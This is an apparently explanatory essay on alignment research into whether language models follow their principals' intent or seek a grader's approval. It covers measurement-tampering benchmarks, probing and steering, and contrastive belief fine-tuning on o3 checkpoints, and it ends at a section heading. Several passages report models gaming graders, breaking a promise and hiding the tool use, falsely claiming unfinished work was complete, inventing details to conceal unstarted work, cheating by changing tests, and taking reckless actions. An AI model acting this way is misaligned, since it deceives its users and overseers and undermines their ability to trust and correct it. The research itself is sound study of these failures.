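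This model wasn't reliably following intent, but predicting the supervisor doesn't explain its mistakes well either, since nothing in its training labels rewarded disobedience for money. Its choices resembled a much simpler rule of picking the response that was more predictable as text. The model agreed with that rule on 70 per cent of the test examples and was right on only 66 per cent. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it had learned features common in its pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, though they call their evidence for this weak. A wrong answer on an uncheckable task can therefore come from a third rule that depends on neither the principal's meaning nor the supervisor's opinion.

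### Successes that only look real

The SmartVault case requires a harder test, in which the visible evidence is misleading. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for this purpose. Each example includes several measurements of whether something good happened. The measurements are always right in the *trusted* examples, but in the *untrusted* ones they sometimes all indicate a success that didn't happen. The researchers know which successes are fake but withhold this information during training.

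| Dataset | Measurements | How they can mislead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three properties of a simulated vault | Code changes what the vault reports | Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor finds in three checks | The AI in the story plans to deceive the auditor | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
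| Rewritten texts | Three features of the new text | Unrelated instructions add similar features | The best technique beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Computer programs | Results of five to ten tests | A wrong program passes every test | No technique closed much of the gap to the ceiling |

In the first dataset, short Python programs put a diamond in a vault, and then a protector and a robber each act on it. A robber might remove the diamond after other code has changed the vault so that it still reports a diamond's shine. There are 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake successes. A technique's score is the probability that it rates a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing gets 0.5. (The paper is inconsistent about how close the best techniques came to the ceiling on this dataset.)

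The stories are the most informative about the two rules. A classifier that had seen the withheld answers could separate real successes from fake ones almost perfectly, so the model was able to distinguish them. But some classifiers trained on the trusted examples scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the fakes higher. What they had learned from checkable cases failed when an AI set out to deceive its auditor.

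The programs are closest to the engineer's problem but provide weaker evidence. The models were poor at judging whether a program was correct even when trained on the right answers, and Roger and colleagues blame this for most of the low scores.

The technique that did best on the stories used disagreements between measurements. If the bank's website reports a profit but the bank denies it over the phone, someone may have tampered with the website. A classifier can be trained on such cases to recognize tampering, then applied to cases where every measurement agrees. The technique requires some attempts at deception to fail.

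In these experiments, the researchers wrote or generated the misleading examples themselves, and the models only had to classify them. No model tampered with anything. The results are therefore evidence about what a model learns from trusted examples, but they don't measure how often an assistant would exploit misleading evidence.

### Training models to admit errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested the last row of the opening table, in which someone asks the model directly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a false answer in half of them. In every conversation, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

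The researchers next gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective. In one, its instructions were to book flights for a group of visitors only with American Airlines, although other flights were far cheaper, and to keep this secret. Afterwards, they asked whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and falsely reported one in at most 1 per cent of the runs without a hidden objective. Its *F1 score*, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

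The low rate of false confessions rules out a general habit of agreeing with accusations. The model's answers depended on information the questioner didn't have, as a direct translator's would. However, that information was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. Li and colleagues found that the model would confess its objective whether or not it had achieved it. Reporting that a database repair looks right but will fail in heavy traffic is harder, because nobody has told the model that the repair will fail.

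The original model's denials are also weak evidence that it was predicting approval, since it had instructions to keep the secret. The people who wrote the 770 conversations knew which answers were false, so no convincing lie earned approval. The experiment shows that honesty about checkable mistakes can carry over to a very different kind of question. It doesn't show whether that honesty would last through further training by a supervisor who rewards convincing denials. The fine-tuned model was also just as likely as before to carry out the hidden objective.

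Other researchers have found that fairly general training can make models more honest. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared methods for making models more honest, using a collection of models that state things they believe to be false. The best methods were fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and adding prompts that encourage honesty.

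Anthropic has used scenarios from MASK, a 2025 benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy, to establish what a model believes. Researchers ask the model a question in a neutral setting, then ask it again under pressure, for example after telling it that it manages a family's public image. If the model contradicts its first answer, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. Consistent answers are harder to interpret, because a human simulator might give the same wrong answer both times. A neutral questioner and one with a stake in the answer can share a misconception.

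These experiments also need a control for the effects of fine-tuning. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training models on either true or false answers to questions such as whether a text's author was male or female. Some of the false answers contradicted the reasoning just before them. The researchers then tested the models on unrelated subjects, including topics that the Chinese state censors. Training on true answers changed the models' behaviour in the same way as training on false ones. If the researchers had tested only the models trained on true answers, they might have attributed the change to honesty.

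### The right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one

If researchers could read what a model has worked out, they might not have to rely on what it tells them. Mallen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. For example, the mistake on addition problems was to raise the first digit of the sum by one, so a model prompted with Bob's name should accept 65 as the sum of 21 and 34.

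A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Mallen and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use one layer's activations to estimate whether a statement is true. They trained the probes only on prompts with Alice, where the true answer and the model's output are the same, so the probes could have learned to detect either one. In the same way, a model trained on data that fits both rules could have learned either rule.

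They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob. Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the true answer when the model gave the false one. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference between the results for false and true outputs.

In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and used them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Here the score is the probability that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one. The best method scored 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 for probes that had learned Bob's answers and a ceiling of 0.87 for probes that had learned the truth from Alice's prompts. The share of the gap recovered was

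(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75 per cent when calculated from the unrounded scores. So a probe trained on questions that people can check can carry over to harder questions on which the model's output is wrong.

The quirky models may have made this fairly easy. Their fine-tuning changed only a small part of each network. When the researchers fine-tuned whole networks instead, the best method recovered 69 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the same models with the lighter fine-tuning. Developers train commercial models far more heavily. Bob's mistakes also followed simple rules and depended on a name in the prompt, so the models could reproduce them without predicting what a supervisor would notice.

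Probes aren't always necessary. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word both by examining the model's internals and by methods that used only its outputs.

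### Changing a representation to see what it does

To tell which rule a model follows, researchers have to find out which representation its output depends on. Finding a representation of the truth inside the model isn't enough, because a model that predicts approval can compute the proper fix first and then predict whether the engineer would accept it. Finding a representation of the grader isn't enough either, as explained earlier.

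Researchers can test whether a model's output depends on a pattern in its activations by changing the activations while the model is running, a technique called *steering*. If adding or removing the pattern changes the output, but adding or removing a random pattern of the same size doesn't, then the output probably depends on the original pattern.

A probe's accuracy at reading the truth from a model's activations is a poor guide to how much the model uses that information. Mallen and colleagues compared two kinds of probe that recovered almost the same share of the gap on average, 68 and 69 per cent. One used logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, and the other used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Changing the pattern found by the second probe had a much larger effect on the model's output than changing the pattern found by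 the first. Someone who had tested only the first might have concluded that the model made little use of that information.

The SmartVault shows which changes would separate the two reporters. Suppose the thief has stolen the diamond and is feeding the camera an old recording. A researcher who could edit the predictor's conclusions one at a time would see these answers to "Where is the diamond?":

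| Change inside the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gone | Safe |
| From "diamond gone" to "diamond in place" | Safe | Safe |
| From "video shows a diamond" to "video shows an empty pedestal" | Gone | Gone |

Each edit changes the answer of only one reporter. The researcher has to make the edits in a case like this one, where the video doesn't depend on the diamond. With a working camera, changing the diamond's location would also change the predicted video, so both reporters would change their answers. Real activations are also much harder to edit cleanly, since one pattern can contribute to many calculations.

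### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has looked for signs that its own models internally represent the grader, and its evidence from Claude Opus 4.8 is mostly observational. A monitor found unspoken reasoning about graders in some training episodes. Højmark and colleagues report that early versions of the model also wrote openly about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their output to suit. Anthropic called the tendency "concerning", according to *41 days*, but *Claude Opus 4.8*, a wiki summary of the model's system card, says it didn't lead to worse outward behaviour. A monitor like this can detect that a model represents its grader, but it can't show how that representation affects the model's behaviour.

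Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that signs of grader awareness differed between kinds of coding environment and were less common in deployment. When researchers steered the model away from awareness of its grader, it communicated differently in coding tasks.

Digital Applied (2026), a secondary source, reports that in coding environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed hidden grader awareness and 6 per cent showed the model actively exploiting the grader. The awareness reportedly affected how the model presented its work, such as whether it added hedges and displays of transparency, but not the code itself.

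This is better evidence than a probe alone because changing the representation changed what the model did. In those environments, the model probably wrote some of its text for the grader's benefit, which is a limited form of reward-seeking. This doesn't show that the model would choose the random pause over the proper fix. If the code stayed the same, as Digital Applied reports, the steering experiment gave no sign of the kind of failure the engineer would care about most. The model could also be using its idea of the grader partly to explain its work more clearly, although displays of transparency don't make code easier to check.

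Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions cross a line. Ignorance is therefore a less likely explanation. But the model might have expected the user to approve, or it might have given the assigned goal too much weight. These two explanations would need different tests.

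### When the model recognizes the test

A capable model may notice that a researcher is testing it. An approval-predicting model may then treat the researcher as another supervisor and do what it thinks the researcher wants to see. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model had to choose between users' preferences and a grader's. It sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that. The choice looked like intent-following, but the model's stated reason was approval. This is one reason they change a model's beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

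*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's methods, argues that the company underestimates how often the model recognizes that it is being evaluated. It also points out that monitoring written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, and that the automated evaluators mostly come from the same family of models, so they may share its assumptions. The critique claims that these methods don't justify Anthropic's confidence in some of its conclusions, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

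Steering offers a partial check here too. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both include experiments that suppress the model's internal representation of being evaluated. Researchers could do the same while testing a model on the engineer's 30 deceptive faults. If the model submits the proper fix when it recognizes a test, but the random pause when they suppress that recognition, it probably submitted the proper fix to win the researchers' approval. They would first have to check that the suppression hadn't also made the model worse at repairing databases.

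## Can changing what a model believes about its grader show which rule it follows?

Researchers can remove one obvious sign of a test by changing the model's beliefs about its grader beforehand and leaving the grader out of the prompt. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research did this with *checkpoints* of o3, copies saved at different points in its training. They taught two copies of the same late checkpoint opposite beliefs about what its grader rewarded. One copy then broke an explicit promise in 87 per cent of runs, while the other did so in 9 per cent.

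### Reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs

In another of their tests, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. This is an example of *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when that goes against what users or developers want. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that checks the model's behaviour in use.

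Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A model that keeps the engineer's test log clean only out of habit, without representing a grader, would still submit the random pause, but its behaviour would not change, so it would not count as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is therefore only one way of following the approval-predicting rule. Reward-seeking can also vary with the task, since a model may take graders into account when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

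The simplest way to change a model's beliefs is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. The researchers also tried this, and detected reward-seeking in both early and late checkpoints. But the results depended on details that shouldn't matter. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When the researchers added a short tag containing the words "subtle bug", the model went against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described the stated conflict as a possible trap.

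### Teaching a belief with invented documents

The alternative is synthetic document finetuning, which Marks and colleagues had already used to give models beliefs about reward models. The researchers first describe a world in which, say, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks. A language model extracts separate facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents (around 10 million tokens), such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The researchers then train the model under study to predict these documents, much as in pretraining. Later programming prompts don't mention the grader's preference, but the model may recall it from this training.

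Most of the experiments used three choices of programming style that don't affect whether a program is correct. Python programmers can build a list with a one-line expression called a list comprehension or with a longer loop. They can put text in single or double quotation marks, and they can write code that catches errors and carries on or code that stops at the first error. A model that aims only to write correct programs has no reason to change its style when its beliefs about the grader change.

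The documents describe only what the grader and other parties prefer. If they had also described AI models acting on those preferences, the trained model might simply have imitated those models.

### Why the method needs two opposed beliefs

Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader. Or it may be trying to please users, having inferred that they like comprehensions because a company would presumably reward what its customers want. The researchers call this inference *belief transfer*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the work, also mentions that thousands of documents about comprehensions may just make comprehensions more salient.

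Belief transfer spoiled the first experiments. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU regulation that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Models like this changed their style by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the experiments couldn't show which party each model had learned to please.

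The solution, *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*, is to teach opposed beliefs. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and that the developer, represented by OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

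| What the model does | First copy writes | Second copy writes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | Comprehensions | Loops | Positive |
| Follows the developer | Loops | Comprehensions | Negative |
| Ignores both | Its usual style | Its usual style | Zero |

Belief transfer can no longer explain a positive gap, because the model has direct evidence that the developer wants the opposite of what the grader wants. Salience can't easily explain it either, since both copies train on equal amounts of text about each style. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because a model would score zero if it gave the two parties equal weight or if it never recalled the documents while programming.

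The full experiments compared the grader, the users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law was a control because a model has little reason to think about it while writing a short program.

### A promise to a supervisor

The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model needs an editing tool to finish a program but can't use the tool without extra permissions. To get them, it has to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then keep the promise and report that it couldn't finish, or break the promise and finish the program.

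The researchers taught one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They taught another copy the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
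|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

A gap in percentage points can hide a strong effect when a rate starts near 0 or 100 per cent, because it has little room to move. The researchers therefore report most of their style results in log-odds. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the gap is the difference between the two copies. For the late checkpoint, this gives

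ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) ≈ 1.901 + 2.314 ≈ 4.2

and for the early one

ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) ≈ −0.405 + 1.153 ≈ 0.75

Reversing the beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one. These figures are calculated directly from the published percentages. The paper's formula also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so that a rate of 0 or 100 per cent doesn't give an infinite result, but with about 300 runs behind each percentage, this would hardly change either figure.

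The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of the documents. Its behaviour barely changed when it believed the grader rewarded completion, but it kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Both beliefs made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than it had before. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general, regardless of who wanted it.

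When the model had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at any cost, it broke its promise in only 9 per cent of runs, compared with 87 per cent under the other set of beliefs. The first result alone would make the model look honest, but a model that valued honesty for its own sake would have kept the promise under both sets of beliefs. A model that followed leadership would have broken it more often when it believed leadership wanted the task finished at any cost.

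In one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, which would fail unless the checkpoint edited the file. It made the promise, broke it by using the tool, and didn't tell the user it had done so.

The pattern appeared again in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. Reversing the beliefs had little effect on the early checkpoint but a large effect on the late one. The promise test resembles situations in the documents, so it probably gave the model an unusually good chance of recalling them. The second test is some evidence that the effect also occurs in situations less like those in the documents.

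### Checking the method on models with known aims

To check that the method could tell different motives apart, the researchers tested it on three *model organisms*, models trained to have a known trait. Starting from gpt-oss-120b, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please OpenAI's leadership and one to please users. They then taught copies of each model opposite beliefs about who prefers which programming style. The method correctly identified whom the first two models were trained to please on all four sets of programming tasks. On short Python exercises, for example, reversing the beliefs about the grader and users changed the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions by 81 points.

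The user-pleasing model showed the expected preference for users only on the short exercises. On the other three sets, it slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader on all four sets, and the extra training had to overcome that preference. The training did move the model towards users on every set, and when the researchers added more training data during development, the remaining preference for the grader shrank.

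They also argue that this model learned its role less well than the other two. Asked which party it tried to please, it named users 82 per cent of the time, while the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models named their own parties 99 and 94 per cent of the time. But its behaviour fits this explanation less well. In a separate test where the parties wanted different things, it chose the users' option 72 per cent of the time, and the other two chose their own parties' options 67 and 70 per cent of the time. Each rate comes from only 54 runs, so the differences mean little, but the results give no sign that the user-pleasing model was weaker in practice.

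A positive gap could also arise because the documents about the grader are more convincing than the ones about users, which would bias every comparison between the two. Finding one in a single model is therefore weak evidence that the model follows its grader. If the gap differs between two versions of a model, that is better evidence, because both versions learn from the same documents.

Two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, allowed a comparison of this kind. Redwood had rewarded them for passing programming tests, and they had learned to cheat by changing the tests. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions, before and after that training:

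| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so the training had apparently taught these models more than one specific behavior. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b started reward-seeking sooner and reasoned about it more openly, which fits its larger increase. The results for Kimi K2.5 are harder to interpret because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi, which was made by Moonshot AI, has no obvious reason to treat OpenAI's leadership as an authority.

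### The rise during o3's training

The researchers used four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that had increased o3's reasoning about graders. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, and then tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks. Ten sets placed the tasks inside a scenario such as disabling a safety monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

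The average gap in the grader's favour across the 14 sets grew from the first checkpoint to the last, whether the other party was users, leadership or EU law. The gap between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. This helps rule out the idea that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to all documents, because they should then have responded more strongly to the other parties too.

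The increase was clear in every grader comparison on the short Python exercises and the promise tasks. It was less certain on a set of more realistic programming exercises, where the researchers estimated only a 60 to 81 per cent probability that the gap had grown, depending on which party the grader was compared with. On a set that combined programming with ethical dilemmas, they estimated a 17 per cent probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown, so it had probably shrunk.

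These probabilities account for the limited number of test runs but not for chance differences between rounds of document training, because the researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated the training for one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by no more than four points. But the five rounds shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

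### Recalling one party and forgetting the other

Memory could explain part of the increase. When asked directly, all four checkpoints could recall what the documents had taught them. But while programming, the late checkpoint mentioned these preferences more often than the early one, and nearly all the mentions were about the grader. On the ten scenario-based sets, the share of the longest responses that mentioned any preference rose from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent.

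Højmark and colleagues tried to remove this difference by counting only responses that recalled a preference correctly. The grader's advantage still appeared to grow, with a probability above 99 per cent in each comparison. But this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the ten scenario-based sets. It also accepted responses that recalled only the grader's preference. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader rewarded single quotation marks, but not that leadership preferred double ones, and used single ones. It may therefore not have been choosing the grader over its developer.

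Some evidence suggests that what a model recalls depends on which party it has learned to please. After training on opposed beliefs, the model that pleases leadership correctly recalled the preference of EU law only 27 per cent of the time. In 18 per cent of its answers, it remembered both preferences and then gave the one that leadership would like. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, its recall was perfect. Selective recall may therefore be part of reward-seeking and not just an error in measuring it.

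The distinction would still matter to a developer. If a model loses track of what the user wants while reasoning about the grader, a reminder might be enough. A reminder would do little if the model keeps track of the user's wishes but overrides them, as the late checkpoint did in the promise example.

### Safety training and replication

The o3 checkpoints had not gone through safety training, and the researchers did not apply the method to the released model. A reader commenting on Højmark and colleagues' summary on the online forum LessWrong expected safety training to give OpenAI's preferences more influence relative to the grader's, but noted that gpt-oss-120b has had safety training and still tended to favour the grader's preferences. The researchers worry that such training might only teach a reward-seeking model which behaviour graders reward in each setting.

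In *inoculation prompting*, developers instruct a model to misbehave during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave without instructions. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking*, a follow-up from the same team, suggests that this would slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it, and could even speed it up where the model doesn't notice a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants.

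The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. A replication would be valuable because the researchers adjusted their documents and training method extensively before the results became reliable. They also count it in the method's favour that it showed the increase they expected, when stating the preferences in prompts had not. The Redwood models best address this concern, because someone else had trained them and the researchers applied the same method to them with the same settings. The team has released its documents, so others can try the method on their own models.

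The method may also stop working as models improve, because a more capable model might notice that the documents are false. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for signs of suspicion and found one, in which a model considered that what it had learned about the grader might be a distraction. The search couldn't find doubts that a model didn't write down. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers thought that developers could probably train even current models to recognize false facts.

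### Approval as an end or as a means

A model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a way to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining that would change that goal. Both kinds of model would side with the grader in these experiments, so the gap can't distinguish them. They could behave very differently later, because a model that uses approval as a means has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that can no longer affect its goal.

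*11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* proposes testing whether a model seeks approval as a means or as an end by changing its beliefs about the grader's power instead of the grader's preferences. A model that seeks approval as a means should lose interest in it after learning that graders have no influence over whether it achieves its long-term goal, while one that seeks approval as an end should keep seeking it.

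Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives similar to reward-seeking. A model might want training to reinforce each of its actions, or it might want developers to deploy it, regardless of its reward. A model that wanted deployment could also side with the grader against users if it believed that high scores lead to deployment. The gap is therefore evidence that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but it doesn't show why they do.

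### From quotation marks to payment faults

The style tests use a task that is easy to check, since anyone can see whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. They require the model to know that two parties want different things and to act on what one of them wants. In the double payment example, the engineer and the company want the same thing, but the engineer can't see that the random pause fails. To take advantage of this, a model would have to know the proper fix and predict the engineer's mistake, and the contrastive experiments don't measure either ability.

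They are more informative about what a model does with such a prediction. A model could foresee that the engineer would approve the wrong fix and still submit the right one. On the promise task, the late o3 checkpoint usually acted on what it believed the grader rewarded, even though it had also learned that its developers wanted the opposite. If a checkpoint like this could predict the engineer's mistakes, we would have good reason to worry that it would act on those predictions too. This evidence applies to o3 before safety training, and mostly to short programming tasks. The model might think about its grader more or less often on long projects, where work that can't be checked is more common.

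A small gap would not be very reassuring, because a model that follows the approval-predicting rule out of habit would also produce one. The method might match the engineer's problem more closely if it changed the model's beliefs about what the grader can see. One copy could learn that the grader runs only a few quick tests, and another that it also simulates heavy traffic, while both learn that the company wants every customer to pay once. An intent-following model that knew the proper fix would submit it in both cases.

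## What do current models do on tasks that are hard to check?

The owner of a long research or software project often can't tell how good the finished work is. Much of the evidence about what models do on such projects comes from their users. Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from Redwood Research, gives an unusually detailed account. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks, often leaving the models to work alone for long periods. He found that they played down problems in their work and often reported that they had finished when they clearly hadn't.

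### Unfinished work that looks finished

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other things while waiting, and to let it be interrupted at various points. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running the old ones, and it didn't add any way to interrupt the program. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

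Other cases followed the same pattern. A model setting up new computers ran a script that printed error messages, then reported that the task was done. Another model merged several competing solutions without mentioning that one of them scored well only by cheating. Both acknowledged the problem as soon as he asked. The skipped parts were usually the harder ones, where nobody would immediately notice a gap.

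Greenblatt calls this tendency *apparent-success-seeking*. The model tries to appear to have done well on many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other aims. This is close to approval-predicting, but he suspects it comes mostly from a mix of motives that training rewarded, like the patchwork of habits described earlier, rather than from a single aim. He doesn't regard it as intentional sabotage.

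### What the admissions show

If a model admits a problem as soon as someone asks, it may have known about the problem all along. This is the more likely explanation for the failed script, because the model had already seen the error messages. It is less clear for the conversion, since the model might have checked its work properly only after learning from the question what to look for. In another case, Greenblatt asked to see some questions from a dataset that a model had built, and the questions gave away part of their answers. The model showed him a neat sample without comment, then found the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. It may have been hiding the flaw, or it may not have looked for one until he asked.

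The admissions are also weak evidence against approval-predicting. A user who asks whether the work is complete can check the files, so falsely saying yes might not win approval.

The models responded much more readily to a hint from a person than to criticism from an AI reviewer. When an AI reviewer pointed out that part of a task was missing, the models often called it future work or claimed to be short of time when there was no time limit, and the reviewer often accepted these excuses. Sincere error doesn't explain this difference well, because a model that honestly thought it had finished would have the same reason to disagree with a person as with an AI reviewer. However, the models may have learned to give a person's wishes more weight than another model's, which an intent-following model might also do.

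Models don't always admit the problem to people either. A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. A version of Claude Mythos Preview had never started part of a task. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it. This fits the approval-predicting rule much better than a quick admission does. Another commenter, who works at an AI company, agrees that early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally concealed mistakes but believes that the final version doesn't.

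### Running out of context

Opus 4.5 often stopped shortly before it filled its 200,000-token *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When the window is full, the surrounding software has to summarize the earlier text or end the run, and either could spoil the result. A model might therefore hurry to finish for a reason unrelated to approval.

A shortage of context space explains the early stopping better than it explains the misleading reports, because a model short of space could still report what it had left out. It also explains less of what Opus 4.6 did. That model had a context window of 1 million tokens but still tended to stop early after perhaps 500,000 to 700,000, although less often and less severely. Greenblatt suggests that training may have rewarded finishing sooner, for example through a penalty on length. A habit learned that way could persist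 even when the model had plenty of space left.

### How far one user's experience goes

These observations come mainly from one expert who uses models in an unusual way. Greenblatt gives them very hard tasks, many outside ordinary software engineering, and often has one model direct others without supervision. He expects the problems to be less common when a person works closely with a model on typical programming tasks. His comparison of the two models is also uncertain because his work changed at about the time Opus 4.6 came out. For example, he saw more cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had also started giving models more of the kinds of tasks that encourage it.

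The commenter from the AI company accepts that the problems are real and more common than they had thought. But they think the models follow simple habits that work well on easily verified tasks and make only a superficial effort on the rest, without modeling the training process or planning how to deceive anyone. Another commenter thinks Greenblatt's examples are what we should expect from models doing their best to produce whatever training would reward. Under either account, the engineer would get a poor repair with a confident report, so Greenblatt's examples can't show which is right.

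A reader of the essay on Redwood Research's site asks how anyone can tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. Greenblatt says he often can't. A commenter on the forum version argues that lack of ability might be the more serious problem, because developers could train away obvious bluffing and still have models whose solutions to hard problems look right to people and to the models themselves but are wrong.

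The head of a software security company describes the opposite failure, in which a model that finds no real vulnerabilities in a customer's program tends to report harmless features as security problems. Apparent-success-seeking would explain this, since reporting them makes the review look thorough. But a request to look for vulnerabilities may also suggest that there are some, and Greenblatt has seen models take such a request as a hint. A sincere misreading of the request would therefore explain the behavior about as well.

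Some people at AI companies view current models much more favourably. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written by an Anthropic researcher in late 2025, says that most of them are "pretty well aligned" and that people can still understand what the models are doing by reviewing their work directly. Greenblatt's examples don't contradict the second claim, since anyone who read the converted program carefully would have seen that it still used the old functions. But users delegate long tasks partly to avoid that reading, and may look only at the final report.

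### Habits from badly graded tasks

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay that describes its explanations as speculative, suggests that the cause may lie in the tasks used for reinforcement learning. Even careful people write tasks that a model can't pass honestly. OpenAI audited part of a well-known programming benchmark and found that 18.8 per cent of the audited tasks tested for features that the problem description didn't mention. A model trained on tasks like these would earn more reward by finding out what the tests required than by following the description.

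A training task may also give the model no simulated user to tell when it is stuck. Suppose the model has run out of honest ideas, and a trick would fool the tests one time in 50. Admitting that it is stuck earns no reward, while the trick earns 0.02 on average, so training strengthens the trick. Developers can add tasks that reward an admission, but if all of those tasks are short, the model may learn to admit defeat after ten minutes but never after ten hours. The essay also suggests, without direct evidence, that many simulated users are inconsistent with one another, which would leave persistence as the safest general habit.

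This account fits cheating better than it fits Opus's early stopping. A model that had learned never to give up should work for too long, so the early stopping would need a separate cause, such as the penalty on length. Some users see cheating constantly and others hardly ever, and the essay suggests this may be because their requests resemble different training tasks.

Perfect grading might not prevent these habits from forming. In an experiment the essay describes, researchers told a model that it could write code specifically to pass incorrect tests, then removed every solution that did so. They trained a model on the remaining solutions without giving it that permission, and it still exploited tests far more often than before. According to the essay, a correct solution can come from reasoning that also considered cheating, and training strengthens that reasoning along with the solution.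 If this is right, a company that rewarded only correct repairs could still train a model inclined to look for shortcuts.

### A measurement that depends on how one counts cheating

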